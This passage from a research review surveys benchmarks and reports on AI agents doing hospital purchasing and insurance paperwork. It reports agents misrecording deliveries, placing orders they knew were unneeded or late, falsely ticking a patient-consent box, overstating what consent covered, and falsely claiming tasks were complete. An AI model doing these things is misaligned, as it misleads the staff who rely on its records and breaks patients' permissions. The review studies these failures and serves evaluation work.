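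Shortages can be severe, as when a recent disruption affected 60% of US production of intravenous fluids. Purchasing staff may notice a shortage first, but Healthcare Purchasing News stresses that clinicians must decide whether an alternative is suitable. An agent can list the alternatives in stock and point out differences in size, material or compatibility with the hospital's equipment. If clinicians have already approved a list of substitutes, the agent can propose one immediately.

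A recall requires more detail than an ordinary order because it often applies only to certain batches. The item master identifies the product but may not include the batch, which should be in the receiving records. An agent can compare a recall notice with those records, list the wards that may have the affected stock and flag any open requisitions for the same product. Staff still have to find and remove the stock.

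Expiry dates can make a cheap order wasteful. Suppose a ward uses two catheters a month and the supplier sells them in boxes of 50 that expire after a year. Of each box, 26 catheters will expire unused. The reorder formula doesn't include shelf life, so the hospital needs a separate limit on how much the agent can request.

### ERP-Bench

Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, tested agents on purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used ERP. Their test, ERP-Bench, published in May, has 300 tasks that they developed with ten ERP specialists. None of the tasks involves a hospital, and most include manufacturing, but 82 involve only buying and are reasonably close to the work of a hospital purchasing department.

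Even in one of the easy tasks, an agent that only tried to spend as little as possible would place the wrong order. Four customers want 32 office privacy panels in total, and the warehouse has 27. The agent has four delivery options for the other five. Two would arrive too late. The express option would cost about $1,903 for five panels, but its unit price would break a rule on the minimum profit margin. The remaining option arrives in time and has a low enough unit price, but the supplier won't sell fewer than 11, so the agent should buy 11 panels for about $3,066.

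Rana and Ivanov used a program to grade the records in Odoo after each attempt, regardless of how the agent had produced them. The program checked whether the agent had followed all the constraints, such as deadlines and suppliers' minimum quantities, and compared the result with an optimal solution, which in most tasks meant the lowest cost. It also checked the record-keeping, including whether the agent had left unrelated customers, suppliers and products unchanged. If an agent broke any constraint, it received no credit for cost or record-keeping.

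The grading seems sound, since on every task an agent that did nothing scored zero and the optimal solution received full marks. By contrast, Rana and Ivanov cite earlier research in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in another well-known benchmark.

Each agent attempted each task five times. Some agents wrote code that sent commands directly to Odoo. Others used a web browser, with a text list of the buttons and fields on each page, or worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. In the table, the first figure is the share of attempts that met every constraint, and the second is the share that received full marks.

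| Model | Code | Browser | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% / 36.5% | 12.7% / 9.5% | 9.5% / 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.5% / 27.6% | 40.1% / 27.3% | 34.0% / 22.3% |
| GLM-5.1 (GLM-5V-Turbo for screenshots) | 45.7% / 30.6% | 2.8% / 2.4% | 0% / 0%, stopped early |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.4% / 8.9% | 1.7% / 1.5% | 0% / 0%, stopped early |

Across the ten combinations that completed the test, agents met every constraint in 25.9% of attempts and received full marks in 17.4%. An attempt could count towards the first figure even if the agent changed unrelated records, because that check is part of record-keeping. A hospital would want agents to meet every constraint and leave unrelated records alone, so 17.4% is the better guide.

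All four models did best with code, though for Claude the advantage over the browser was small. Code was also cheaper. GPT-5.5 cost $5.28 per task with code and $17.65 with a browser, while Claude cost $5.37 with code and $76.88 with a browser. Rana and Ivanov caution that the agents had different tools in each set-up, so the results don't isolate the effect of the interface. Even so, a hospital has good reason to use direct commands if its ERP accepts them. Hospitals have less choice with prior authorisation, where they often have to use the payer's portal.

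With code, GPT-5.5 solved 73.0% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. This measure is less useful for a real hospital, where the first attempt might already have sent an order to a supplier.

When agents met every constraint, their solutions scored an average of 93.4 out of 100 for quality. They usually failed by breaking a rule, and only rarely by choosing a poor plan that followed the rules. This is fairly good news for hospitals, because ordinary software can check many such rules before a requisition reaches an approver. For example, it can compare the price with the contract, or the delivery date with the deadline.

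Timing problems appeared in 68.9% of the failed attempts that used code, and problems with suppliers' prices, quantities or other purchasing rules in 42.8%. Three individual failures would be worrying in a hospital:

- GPT-5.5 worked out that existing stock covered an order, then created a purchase order anyway. Its notes described the purchase as "not strictly necessary".
- In another task, GPT-5.5 recognised that a supplier would deliver too late and still ordered from it.
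- GLM-5.1 recorded components as received before the supplier could have delivered them.

The last of these would undermine a three-way match, because the hospital's records would show a delivery that had not happened.

ERP-Bench's instructions state the rules and goals more clearly than many workplace requests do, so it may overestimate how well agents would perform in a hospital. However, the agents couldn't ask a person for help, and no manager reviewed their orders, so a hospital with good checks might catch some of these errors. Agentic Labs, where Ivanov works, funded the research. Newer models have appeared since the test, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

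### Other tests of purchasing agents

*ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test with almost the same name. Six language models each ran a simulated cereal manufacturer for six rounds of 30 days, deciding on prices, production, purchase orders and finance. If a model proposed something impossible, the simulator skipped or changed that part of the plan and continued.

The available logs contain more than 4,500 of these corrections and related software problems across 1,200 runs. In 82.5% of cases, the simulator skipped production that the factory couldn't carry out, so the results are weak evidence about purchasing errors. They do show that a company can get a good result even when software repeatedly corrects its agent. A hospital should therefore record how often its ERP rejects or changes an agent's requisitions, as well as how many orders are correct.

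Zhang and colleagues also found that which model did best depended on its competitors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest average company value against opponents that followed fixed rules, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best when the six models competed with one another. The two versions of the test had the same winner on only 21 of 100 problems. Hospitals don't compete for sales in this way, but the result is a reason not to choose a purchasing agent based on a single ranking.

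In the procurement task in *EconEvals* (2025), models choose what to buy within a fixed budget. The task measures how often their plans stay within the budget and how much of it they use. Both measures are necessary because a model can easily avoid overspending by buying too little. In a hospital, that could leave a ward without supplies even though spending stayed within budget.

In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe their work with a large supermarket chain on agents that monitor stock, choose suppliers and draft purchase orders. Each order includes a reason for the choice of supplier, and a manager must approve it before it takes effect. They report that the system considerably reduced manual coordination. The design is relevant to hospitals because they also manage perishable stock. However, hospitals may need to consult a doctor before substituting one product for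 another, which supermarkets usually don't.

### What vendors and hospitals report

Software companies describe more independent agents than these results justify. In *The Rise of the Autonomous Enterprise for Healthcare* (Leone), an Oracle executive says agents can reorder stock and switch suppliers within limits the hospital sets. He describes three levels of automation. At the lowest, agents recommend purchases and people approve them. At the next, agents place routine reorders and refer difficult choices to staff. At the highest, restocking runs automatically within the hospital's policies. The article gives no error rates or results from hospitals.

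An earlier, more specific announcement from Oracle (2025) describes software that helps set stock levels, triggers restocking and copies lead times from the item master. The software also adds special requisitions to open purchase orders and keeps item and cost data consistent between the ERP and the EHR. These functions could save staff time, but several are ordinary automation, such as copying lead times from one record to another, which doesn't require a language model.

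Genesis Automation Healthcare, which sells supply software to hospitals, is more cautious. Its agent analyses the cost of surgical supplies and recommends savings, but in *Following Its AHRMM26 Debut, Genesis Opens Agentic AI Design Partner Program* (2026), the company's president says the agent "does not decide". Many hospital managers seem to prefer this approach. McKinsey's *Powering up procurement* reports a survey of more than 100 supply-chain leaders at US health systems, in which 58% thought the most useful systems would assist people or follow rules with little autonomy. The other 42% favoured more independent agents. About 65% forecast that AI would reduce costs by 5% to 10%.

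Houston Methodist in Texas is one hospital system that has announced it will use agents in purchasing. Midstream Health (2026), which supplies the software, said on 7 April that the agents would start in the hospital's supply chain. They look for pricing errors, missing rebates, delayed payments and purchases outside existing contracts. The announcement doesn't mention them raising requisitions or sending orders, and it reports no results. The agents therefore seem mainly to check contracts and payments, leaving staff to decide what to do about any problems.

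Midstream has made similar agreements elsewhere. Mount Sinai (2026), which buys more than $1 billion of supplies, equipment and services a year, announced in March that it would use Midstream's software to find underreported and missing payments. It expected a fivefold return but had not yet measured one. In February, Midstream Health (2026) announced a partnership with CommonSpirit Health, whose chief information officer said the agents had produced "measurable gains within days". Neither the announcement nor the officer's statement includes a figure. CommonSpirit's investment arm owns part of Midstream.

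No hospital appears to have published measured results from an agent that raises purchase requisitions. The closest figures come from Medline, which makes and distributes medical supplies. Its Mpower software predicts shortages and recommends substitutes for staff to approve. Medline told Healthcare Purchasing News that a pilot cut the time to resolve a supply risk from 5–7 business days to about 2.5. In the first 30 days, staff approved substitutes early for more than 300 at-risk products. Hospitals that used a list of pre-approved substitutes also saw a 1–2% increase in the share of orders Medline could fill. These are Medline's own figures, and the article mentions no comparison group. Medline also sells many of the products its software might recommend, so a hospital should check whether the suggested substitutes are the best available or just the ones Medline has in stock.

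## How often agents complete administrative tasks correctly

In 2026, researchers published three sizeable tests of healthcare office work, all using simulated systems. The best agents completed between 28% and 53% of the tasks correctly. They got around 80% of individual steps right in the one test that counted them, but a payer can deny a mostly correct request because of one missing attachment.

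### Whole tasks and individual steps

HealthAdminBench, by Bedi and colleagues, simulates a hospital with four systems: an EHR, two payer portals and a fax service. Of its 135 tasks, 60 involve prior authorisation, 60 involve appeals and other work on denied claims, and 15 involve ordering medical equipment for patients. Bedi says in Stanford Medicine's *The 1 trillion problem AI still cant yet solve* (2026) that the idea came from shadowing billing staff at work, and that "almost no one was measuring whether AI could actually do it". Healthcare administrators helped design the tasks, and two hospital billing experts reviewed a sample of 40.

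Each task has a checklist of required steps, or subtasks, such as finding a diagnosis or attaching a clinical note. The tasks have 1,698 subtasks in total, about 12.6 per task. A program checks 1,177 of them against the final state of the simulated systems. A language model, GPT-5.4, grades the other 521, which involve free text such as notes and reasons for an appeal.

Bedi and colleagues report subtask success, the share of steps an agent got right, and task success, the share of tasks in which it got every step right. Claude Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's tool for operating a computer, had the highest task success, at 36.3%. GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's equivalent, had the highest subtask success, at 82.8%, but its task success was only 26.7%.

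A simple calculation shows why task success is so much lower. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a mistake on one step doesn't affect the others. Its chance of completing a task with $n$ steps is then $p^n$. For GPT-5.4, this gives

$$0.828^{12.6} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9% of tasks. To complete 95% of such tasks, an agent would need to get about 99.6% of its steps right.

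GPT-5.4 completed 27% of the tasks, three times the calculated rate, so its errors must cluster in some tasks. They cluster partly because short tasks offer fewer chances to fail, and also because one mistake tends to cause others. For example, an agent that never finds the payer's rule can't cite it in a note.

The clustering of errors also explains how Claude could complete more tasks while getting fewer steps right (78.4%). If two agents each attempt ten tasks of ten steps and make ten errors, an agent that makes one error in every task completes none of them, while an agent that makes all ten in a single task completes nine. In the tasks they failed, GPT-5.4 missed roughly a quarter of the steps and Claude roughly a third.

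GPT-5.4's lead on subtasks may also be partly due to the grading, because the model graded its own notes. Bedi and colleagues found that human reviewers agreed with its grades 93.3% of the time, but the sample contained only work by Claude.

An agent fails the whole task if it submits a perfect request but leaves a detail out of its note in the EHR, which the payer may never see, so the 36.3% doesn't estimate how many requests a payer would approve. Bedi and colleagues report no score for human staff, so we don't know how often an experienced clerk would pass under the same rules. In a hospital, a member of staff might check an agent's work before the agent submits it, but nobody did so in this test.

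In other ways the test is easier than real work. The patients are fictional, the portals never change, and the agents don't encounter security codes or sessions that time out. Five of the researchers work for a company, Kinetic Systems, and volunteered their time.

### Where the errors occur

Results varied a lot between the three kinds of work. Two of the agents in the table used their developer's own computer-use tool, and the other five used a shared set-up that the researchers built.

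| Task success | Prior authorisation | Appeals and denials | Equipment orders | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tool | 38.3% | 25.0% | 73.3% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's tool | 26.7% | 18.3% | 60.0% | 26.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, common set-up | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 16.7% | 5.0% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
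| GPT-5.4, common set-up | 6.7% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

Equipment orders mostly involve downloading the right documents, faxing them to a supplier and recording that the fax was sent. The two leading agents did this fairly well, although 15 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Appeals are harder because the agent must work out why the payer refused and whether the hospital should contest the decision, resubmit the claim or write off the money. About 72% of the appeals tasks include at least one step that needs clinical or similar judgement, compared with 7% of the equipment orders.

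The results for individual steps fit this explanation. Both leading agents found the information they needed about 96% of the time, but on steps that required judgement, such as noticing that a diagnosis doesn't match a procedure, Claude scored 61.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 77.0%.

The agents also did poorly on the steps that finish a task, such as submitting a form, sending a fax or clearing a referral. Claude got 70.7% of these right and GPT-5.4 got 66.2%. This may be the most worrying result for a hospital because many of these steps are commit actions. The published figures don't show how often an agent took the wrong action rather than none. A wrong action is usually worse because it is harder to undo.

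Bedi and colleagues also read through Claude's attempts and found three patterns behind most of its failures, with similar patterns in other models. Agents often reached the payer's portal before discovering that they needed another fact from the EHR. They rarely went back for it, and many ran out of steps. They also tended to avoid downloading and uploading files, even when the task required an attachment. Finally, agents could see only their most recent steps, and although they had a place to keep notes, they often failed to write down details they needed later.

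Better software seems to have largely fixed the problem with handling documents. Claude handled them correctly 49.3% of the time in the common set-up and 92.3% of the time with Anthropic's tool.

### The effect of the set-up

A model's results depend heavily on the software that shows it the screen and carries out its actions. Switching from the common set-up to the developer's own tool more than doubled Claude's task success rate and more than quadrupled GPT-5.4's. A hospital that compares products by the model they use could therefore choose badly.

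An agent's results also depend on how it sees the page. Claude completed 51.9% of the tasks when the researchers gave it general guidance on using the portals and a text list of the buttons and fields instead of a screenshot. In Rana and Ivanov's purchasing test, ERP-Bench, most agents also did better with text than with screenshots. But the lists in HealthAdminBench had clear, stable labels for every button, which real portals seldom provide.

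Detailed instructions helped even more. Bedi and colleagues wrote complete steps for each task to check that it was possible, and left the results with these instructions out of their main scores. According to Steel, a website that tracks scores on their test, agents in the common set-up completed more than 90% of the tasks with them. If so, agents without the instructions failed mostly because they did not know what to do next.

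Training on similar tasks may be another way to supply that knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen 3.5, a fairly small model, on worked examples from 100 of the tasks. Its success rate on the other 35 rose from 17.1% to 40.0%, compared with 25.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 without that training. The improvement over the original Qwen is statistically significant, but the lead over Claude isn't. All 135 tasks use the same four simulated systems, so the trained model may have learnt those particular screens and could be less familiar with a hospital's own portals.

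Newer models have done better on HealthAdminBench, though perhaps not by much. In mid-May the benchmark's website still listed the number of models tested by Bedi and colleagues as five. Steel's list, last updated on 12 June, adds four models' scores, taken from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each completed 51.9% of the tasks, Mythos Preview 47.4% and Sonnet 4.6 45.2%.

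Anthropic ran these tests itself, with its own version of the benchmark and written guidance for each portal, and used Opus 4.8 to grade the free text. It warns that the scores aren't directly comparable with the published ones. Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus 4.6 from the same generation, beat Opus 4.6's published 36.3% by almost nine points, so the set-up probably explains much of the rise. Within Anthropic's set-up, Mythos 5 completed only nine more tasks than Sonnet 4.6. Each model had a single attempt, so a gap that small could be partly chance.

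Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out in September and has no section on HealthAdminBench.

### Repeated attempts

Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) ran every task in *χ-Bench* three times to measure whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again. The test, also known as CHI-Bench, has 75 tasks, 25 each on a hospital's prior-authorisation requests, a payer's review of such requests, and care management, in which nurses contact high-risk patients and plan their support. The agents work in 20 simulated healthcare apps and have a handbook of 1,290 documents with medical policies, insurance rules and procedures.

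The agents send commands directly to the apps, without having to read screens or find buttons. But the best of the 30 combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed only 28.0% of the tasks on an average attempt. A better interface alone would therefore not be enough for agents to complete these tasks reliably. The tests differ too much to show whether these tasks are harder than those in HealthAdminBench.

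The stricter measure is pass^3, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 18.7%. It completed 14 of the 75 tasks every time and another 15 once or twice, and never completed the other 46. Most of its successes therefore came from tasks it could do reliably. If every task had been equally difficult for it, with a 28% chance of success on each attempt, it would have completed only about 2% of them three times in a row.

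On prior authorisation alone, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex did best on average, at 29.3%. It completed four of the 25 tasks in every trial, six in one or two trials, and 15 in none. Such inconsistency would be awkward for a hospital, because one success might persuade staff that the agent can handle a type of request, and the agent could then fail on the next one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower average of 24.0% but completed five tasks in every trial.

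An attempt cost $1.29 on average with GPT-5.5 and $6.47 with Opus 4.6, but most attempts failed, so each correctly completed task cost about $6 and $23 respectively. The hospital would also have to pay someone to check which attempts had succeeded.

The ranking is somewhat uncertain. A task counts as a success only if it passes both a set of fixed checks and a review by a language model, Claude Opus 4.7. When Chen and colleagues repeated the reviews with GLM-5.2, a model from another company, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while the score for GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%. A healthcare worker checked a small sample of nine of Claude's attempts and agreed with Claude Opus 4.7's review on eight.

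Many of the researchers work for actAVA.ai, the AI company that released the test. Its press release, *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026), says that the best agent fails about seven in ten cases. A language model generated the patients and their charts, and clinicians then reviewed them, although the press release calls these "real clinical cases". People worked through each case to create the reference answers, taking 21 steps on average, so the tasks are possible. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack a strong human baseline.

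### Long queues and two agents

Hospital staff often work through long lists of requests, so Chen and colleagues also gave agents all 25 tasks of one kind in a single session. On prior authorisation, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 29.3% to 8.0% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 24.0% to 8.0%. Across all three kinds of work, the two agents averaged 3.8%.

Neither agent submitted any prior-authorisation requests, although both had started work on most of the cases. The few cases they got right were presumably ones where the correct decision was not to submit. In the sessions the researchers examined, the agents had a median of 21 cases open at once. They moved between cases, saved partial work and rarely finished anything.

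Running out of memory doesn't seem to be the main reason the agents finished so few cases. GPT-5.5 had to condense its record of the session four to six times while working on prior authorisations. Claude had room for the whole session and never had to condense it, but finished about as few cases. A hospital can avoid the memory problem quite easily by having ordinary software start a new session for each request.

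In another experiment, one copy of GPT-5.5 acted for the hospital and another for the payer on 23 prior-authorisation tasks. The hospital's agent had succeeded on these tasks 30.4% of the time by itself, but with both agents the success rate was 0%.

That result understates how well the hospital's agent performed, because a case counted as a success only if both the hospital's agent and the payer's agent did everything correctly. If each agent succeeded about 30% of the time, independently of the other, both would succeed in only about 9% of cases, or two of the 23. Most of the failures were also on the payer's side. The payer's agent never completed the medical director's decision in 18 cases, while the hospital's agent failed to submit only two requests.

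In the experiment, five cases required a call between the hospital's doctor and the payer's, but neither side's agent requested one in any of them. In two other cases, the agents arranged a call that wasn't required.

### Rules and judgement

Chen and colleagues classified 5,886 failed attempts by their main cause:

| Cause of failure | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% | The agent made a wrong medical or procedural judgement |
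| Unfinished work | 23.3% | It never took a required final action |
| Stopping or getting stuck | 15.6% | It ran out of time, repeated itself, closed the case early or refused to act |
| Policy | 13.2% | It usually misread the wording of a rule |
| Tool errors | 10.7% | It sent a faulty command to an app |
| Faults in the test software | 1.0% | The agent was not responsible |
| Invented information | 0.8% | It made something up |

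Invented facts were the rarest cause of failure here, although they are probably the error people associate most with language models. Consistent with this, the prior-authorisation letters in Awan and Raza's study contained no invented clinical facts. In the most common kind of clinical-reasoning failure, the agent found the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Checking that every statement in a request matches the chart would catch few of those failures.

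These shares cover all 30 combinations of model and software and all three kinds of work, so they may not match what a hospital would see from a good agent on prior authorisation. For example, the tool errors came mainly from one software framework, DeepAgents, in which a single faulty command could end the attempt. Another limitation is that a language model did the classification.

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 without the handbook's section on procedures, without its medical library, and without either. On the payer's side, removing the procedures cut success from 32.0% to 17.3%. On the hospital's side, the agent did slightly better with both parts missing than with only one missing. With one part, it kept checking the rules and refused to submit if it was uncertain, whereas with neither it submitted the request and the test's checks accepted it. This comparison doesn't show that an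 agent does better with no handbook than with a complete one. The result also makes the test a poor guide to caution, since an agent that submits without checking the rules could do damage when the request is wrong.

### Correct results by the wrong route

Checking only the final result can miss harm that an agent caused along the way. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) checks each action as the agent takes it. The test covers patient advocacy, which means dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers on a patient's behalf. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones from a single care-advocacy platform, with names and details changed. The researchers are affiliated with Baba, the company the test is named after.

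To pass, an agent must reach every required outcome without breaking a rule. It needs permission for each protected action, such as sending a patient's records to a clinic, and evidence for each fact it uses. It must also avoid specific prohibited actions. Fixed rules in the software, not a language model, decide whether the agent passes, although a language model interprets the agent's messages.

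Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 models three times on every case, for 1,974 attempts. The agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 attempts, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). Most of the models are newer than those in the other two tests. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Reached the outcomes | Also followed the rules | Passed all three attempts | Share of successful outcomes with a broken rule |
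|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 27.7% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 38.3% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% | 29.8% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 19.1% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% | 31.9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 36.2% | 14% |

Claude Opus 5 clearly reached a successful outcome most often, but it has no lead over Grok 4.6 when only successes that followed the rules are counted. With only 47 cases, the differences between the top models on this stricter measure aren't statistically significant. Agents broke a rule in 11% of successful outcomes on the easiest cases and 45% on the hardest.

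In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid programme. Claude Opus 5 asked him for permission to contact his primary care office, and he agreed. On the consent form, the agent ticked a box saying that he had reviewed when the permission would end and how to withdraw it, although it had never discussed either with him. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and membership number, and wrongly said that his consent covered this. Sixteen attempts at this case, by various models, achieved every required outcome, but all sixteen included the same false statement on the form.

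Most of the permission violations (82%) involved a patient's consent. These violations may be less common in a hospital, because US privacy law generally lets hospitals send payers the records needed for payment without asking the patient each time. But agents could make the same kind of mistake with other permissions. For example, an agent might treat a manager's approval of one purchase as approval for a related one.

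When the researchers compared attempts by the same model at the same case, those with a violation were six steps longer on average, so the agents weren't breaking rules to save time. Violations also tended to recur rather than occur at random. Of the model and case pairs with a permission violation, about two-thirds had one in at least two of the three attempts. Repeating a task and comparing the results might therefore miss the problem.

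The agents could open a guide that explained when to get consent, and they did so in 76% of attempts. They broke a permission rule in 29% of the attempts in which they had read the guide, compared with 39% of those in which they hadn't. The guide may not have caused this difference, because the agents chose whether to read it.

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting, and lowering it is cheaper but can also make violations more likely. When Vasudevan and colleagues lowered it for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the share of attempts that reached the intended outcomes fell by only 8.5 percentage points, but the share that reached them and also followed the rules fell from 44.0% to 17.0%. A hospital that checked only outcomes might see the lower setting as a reasonable way to save money.

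An agent's report that it has finished is unreliable. Most unsuccessful attempts (71%) ended because the agent stopped with required work still to do, and only about a fifth because it reached the limit of 150 actions. Of 717 final reports that clearly claimed the work was complete, 233 (32%) were wrong. Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of such claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, in only 30%. Anthropic's September system card says that, in the company's own general tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The card also says that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

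As with HealthAdminBench, the agents did far better when they had the steps in advance. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route through each case that software had already shown to be safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% of attempts, and Muse Spark's from 44.0% to 97.2%. A hospital can't expect the same improvement from its ordinary procedure manuals, because the agents already had 15 general guides when they got the lower scores. The routes were specific to each case, but a hospital could perhaps write similar ones for its most common requests, such as one drug under one payer's policy. Staff would have to update them whenever the payer changed its rules.

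## What happens when the record is incomplete

An agent can follow a procedure correctly and still send a wrong request, because it depends on records that people keep imperfectly. In Awan and Raza's letter study, the prompts contained every fact the models needed. But an agent in a hospital has to find those facts in a chart or a stock system, and it may not be able to tell when one is missing.

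### How records mislead

The same problems occur in charts and in purchasing records.

| Problem | In a patient's chart | In purchasing records |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | The doctor didn't write down why the patient stopped a drug | A ward took gloves without scanning them |
| Held elsewhere | Another clinic prescribed the drug | A ward keeps its own cupboard outside the system |
| Out of date | The latest tuberculosis test is 14 months old | The supplier now takes ten days to deliver, not five |
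| Contradicted | A note says the patient stopped a drug, but the medication record shows she still takes it | The delivery note lists 38 cases and the receipt 40 |
| Copied forward | Last year's count of swollen joints reappears in today's note | A new product has the old product's pack size |
| In an unopened file | A scanned letter lists earlier treatments | A price change is in an email attachment |

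A chart may omit treatments that another clinic gave, so an agent that finds no second arthritis drug can't conclude that the patient never took one. The agent is more likely to catch a contradiction, provided it opens both entries. Copied text is a problem because repetition looks like confirmation. If five notes give the same number of swollen joints, the doctor may have examined the joints only once and copied the result into later notes.

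Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, measured copying in the daily notes of one US intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of copied text in notes by residents (doctors in training) rose from 42% to 56%. The researchers compared the copied text in 173 notes with test results, orders and medication records. They found errors in 149 of the notes (86%), about three per note across the sample. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that had been ordered but was missing from the plan. Another 28% contradicted the other records, and 11% were out of date. One note listed a drug as withheld when the patient was still receiving it.

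These rates come from one reviewer and one intensive care unit. Patients' conditions change quickly there, so notes from an arthritis clinic may go out of date less often. Copying is common elsewhere too. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* cites earlier research in which as much as 58% of a doctor's note repeated that doctor's previous one. The reviewer found the errors by checking notes against other entries in the same system, and an agent could do the same. But this method can't find a treatment that only another clinic recorded, or measure how often an agent would miss a scanned document.

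Stock records can be just as bad. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs compared records with shelves at three of the department's hospitals in Florida. The inspector general's *Audit of VISN 8 Supply Chain Management* (2026) estimates from a sample of 98 products that 78% of 4,255 products had a wrong count. For 58% of those products, the shelf held less than the record showed. The system in Miami listed 6,891 infusion sets for pumps, but the auditors counted 354. With an error that large, software that orders from the recorded count would not reorder until long after the shelf was empty.

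Supervisors blamed technicians for not entering stock changes as they happened. The software made prompt entry harder, since it can lock other staff out of a storeroom's records while one person updates them. At least 3% of products had the wrong conversion between the unit the hospital buys and the unit it hands out. In Gainesville, the system priced each box of one device at $1,130.58, which was the price of a case of four. An agent using that price could get the wrong total even if its arithmetic was correct.

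A second audit covered three hospitals in California and Arizona. VA OIG's *Audit of VISN 22 Supply Chain Management* (2026) estimates that at least 15% of 5,400 products had less stock than recorded and at least 10% had more. These are lower limits, so they aren't directly comparable with Florida's 78%. The auditors chose all six hospitals in the two audits partly because of repeated supply problems, so a typical hospital probably does better. In both audits, about 35% of clinicians who used such supplies had lacked something they needed in the past year. Some in California and Arizona reported delays to care, but none reported harm to a patient.

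The problem also occurs outside the United States. *Inventory management performance of essential medicines in public health facilities* found that stock records in one zone of Ethiopia were 78.3% accurate on average, ranging from 60% to 95% depending on the medicine.

### What an agent can do about a gap

An agent that can't find a fact can invent it, infer it, leave it out, ask someone or stop work on the request. Inventing takes no staff time at first, but it can put a false statement in front of a payer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models. About 1.47% of the sentences contained invented content, and 44% of those inventions could have affected the patient's diagnosis or care. At that rate, a 25-sentence letter would have a 31% chance of containing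 at least one invention, assuming errors occur independently. Letters to payers may differ from clinical notes, so this is only a rough guide.

Inference from an incomplete record is often reasonable. A patient who collected methotrexate every month for 18 months probably took it, but the danger is that the letter will present that guess as a recorded fact. When developers in Taiwan tested a tool for nurses' handover notes, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded, according to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*.

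Leaving a fact out keeps the letter truthful but can lead to the patient being denied approval. In Asgari and colleagues' study, omissions (3.45%) were more common than inventions. Asking a colleague for the missing fact takes their time and may delay the request, though the agent can keep the rest of the draft ready. Stopping without a clear question takes more time because someone has to work out what went wrong and perhaps start again.

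### Experiments with missing details

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested how often models notice that something is missing. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. A good response would point out the gap, ask a question or express suitable uncertainty. Afrasyab also gave the models 100 multiple-choice questions, once with the right answer removed and once with the patient description removed. Both versions added an option to decline to answer, and the instructions mentioned it.

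| Share of confident answers despite the gap | Message cut short | Right answer removed | Patient description removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 15% |

Opus did best in the conversations but worst on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini did worst in the conversations but best when the right answer was missing. Exam-style tests are therefore poor predictors of which model will handle a gap in a chart well.

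For the table, language models from the other three companies scored each model's conversations. When GPT-5.5 scored its own responses, its failure rate fell from 30% to 14%. Even the other companies' models may have been too generous. Of 50 sampled responses, the four models accepted between 66% and 84%, whereas two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. The test also has faults. Afrasyab, who works for the company Kinvectum, checked 33 of the shortened messages and found that 14 could still be answered from what was left.

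Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) report worse results for five models, including GPT-5, in *When Confidence Fails*. They replaced the right answer to 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Even the best models chose that option less than 40% of the time, and a small Llama model chose it 15.6% of the time.

This result is less damning than it sounds. The researchers hadn't removed any information from the questions, so a model could reasonably avoid an option that wasn't quite true. When Afrasyab tried questions from the same collection with the option "None of the other answers is correct", the models declined to choose a wrong answer 59% to 75% of the time. These models were also newer and had clearer instructions, so the option's wording can't explain the whole difference. In *CLEAR* (2026), a similar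 test of 17 models, most declined more often when they reasoned step by step before answering.

### Experiments with false details

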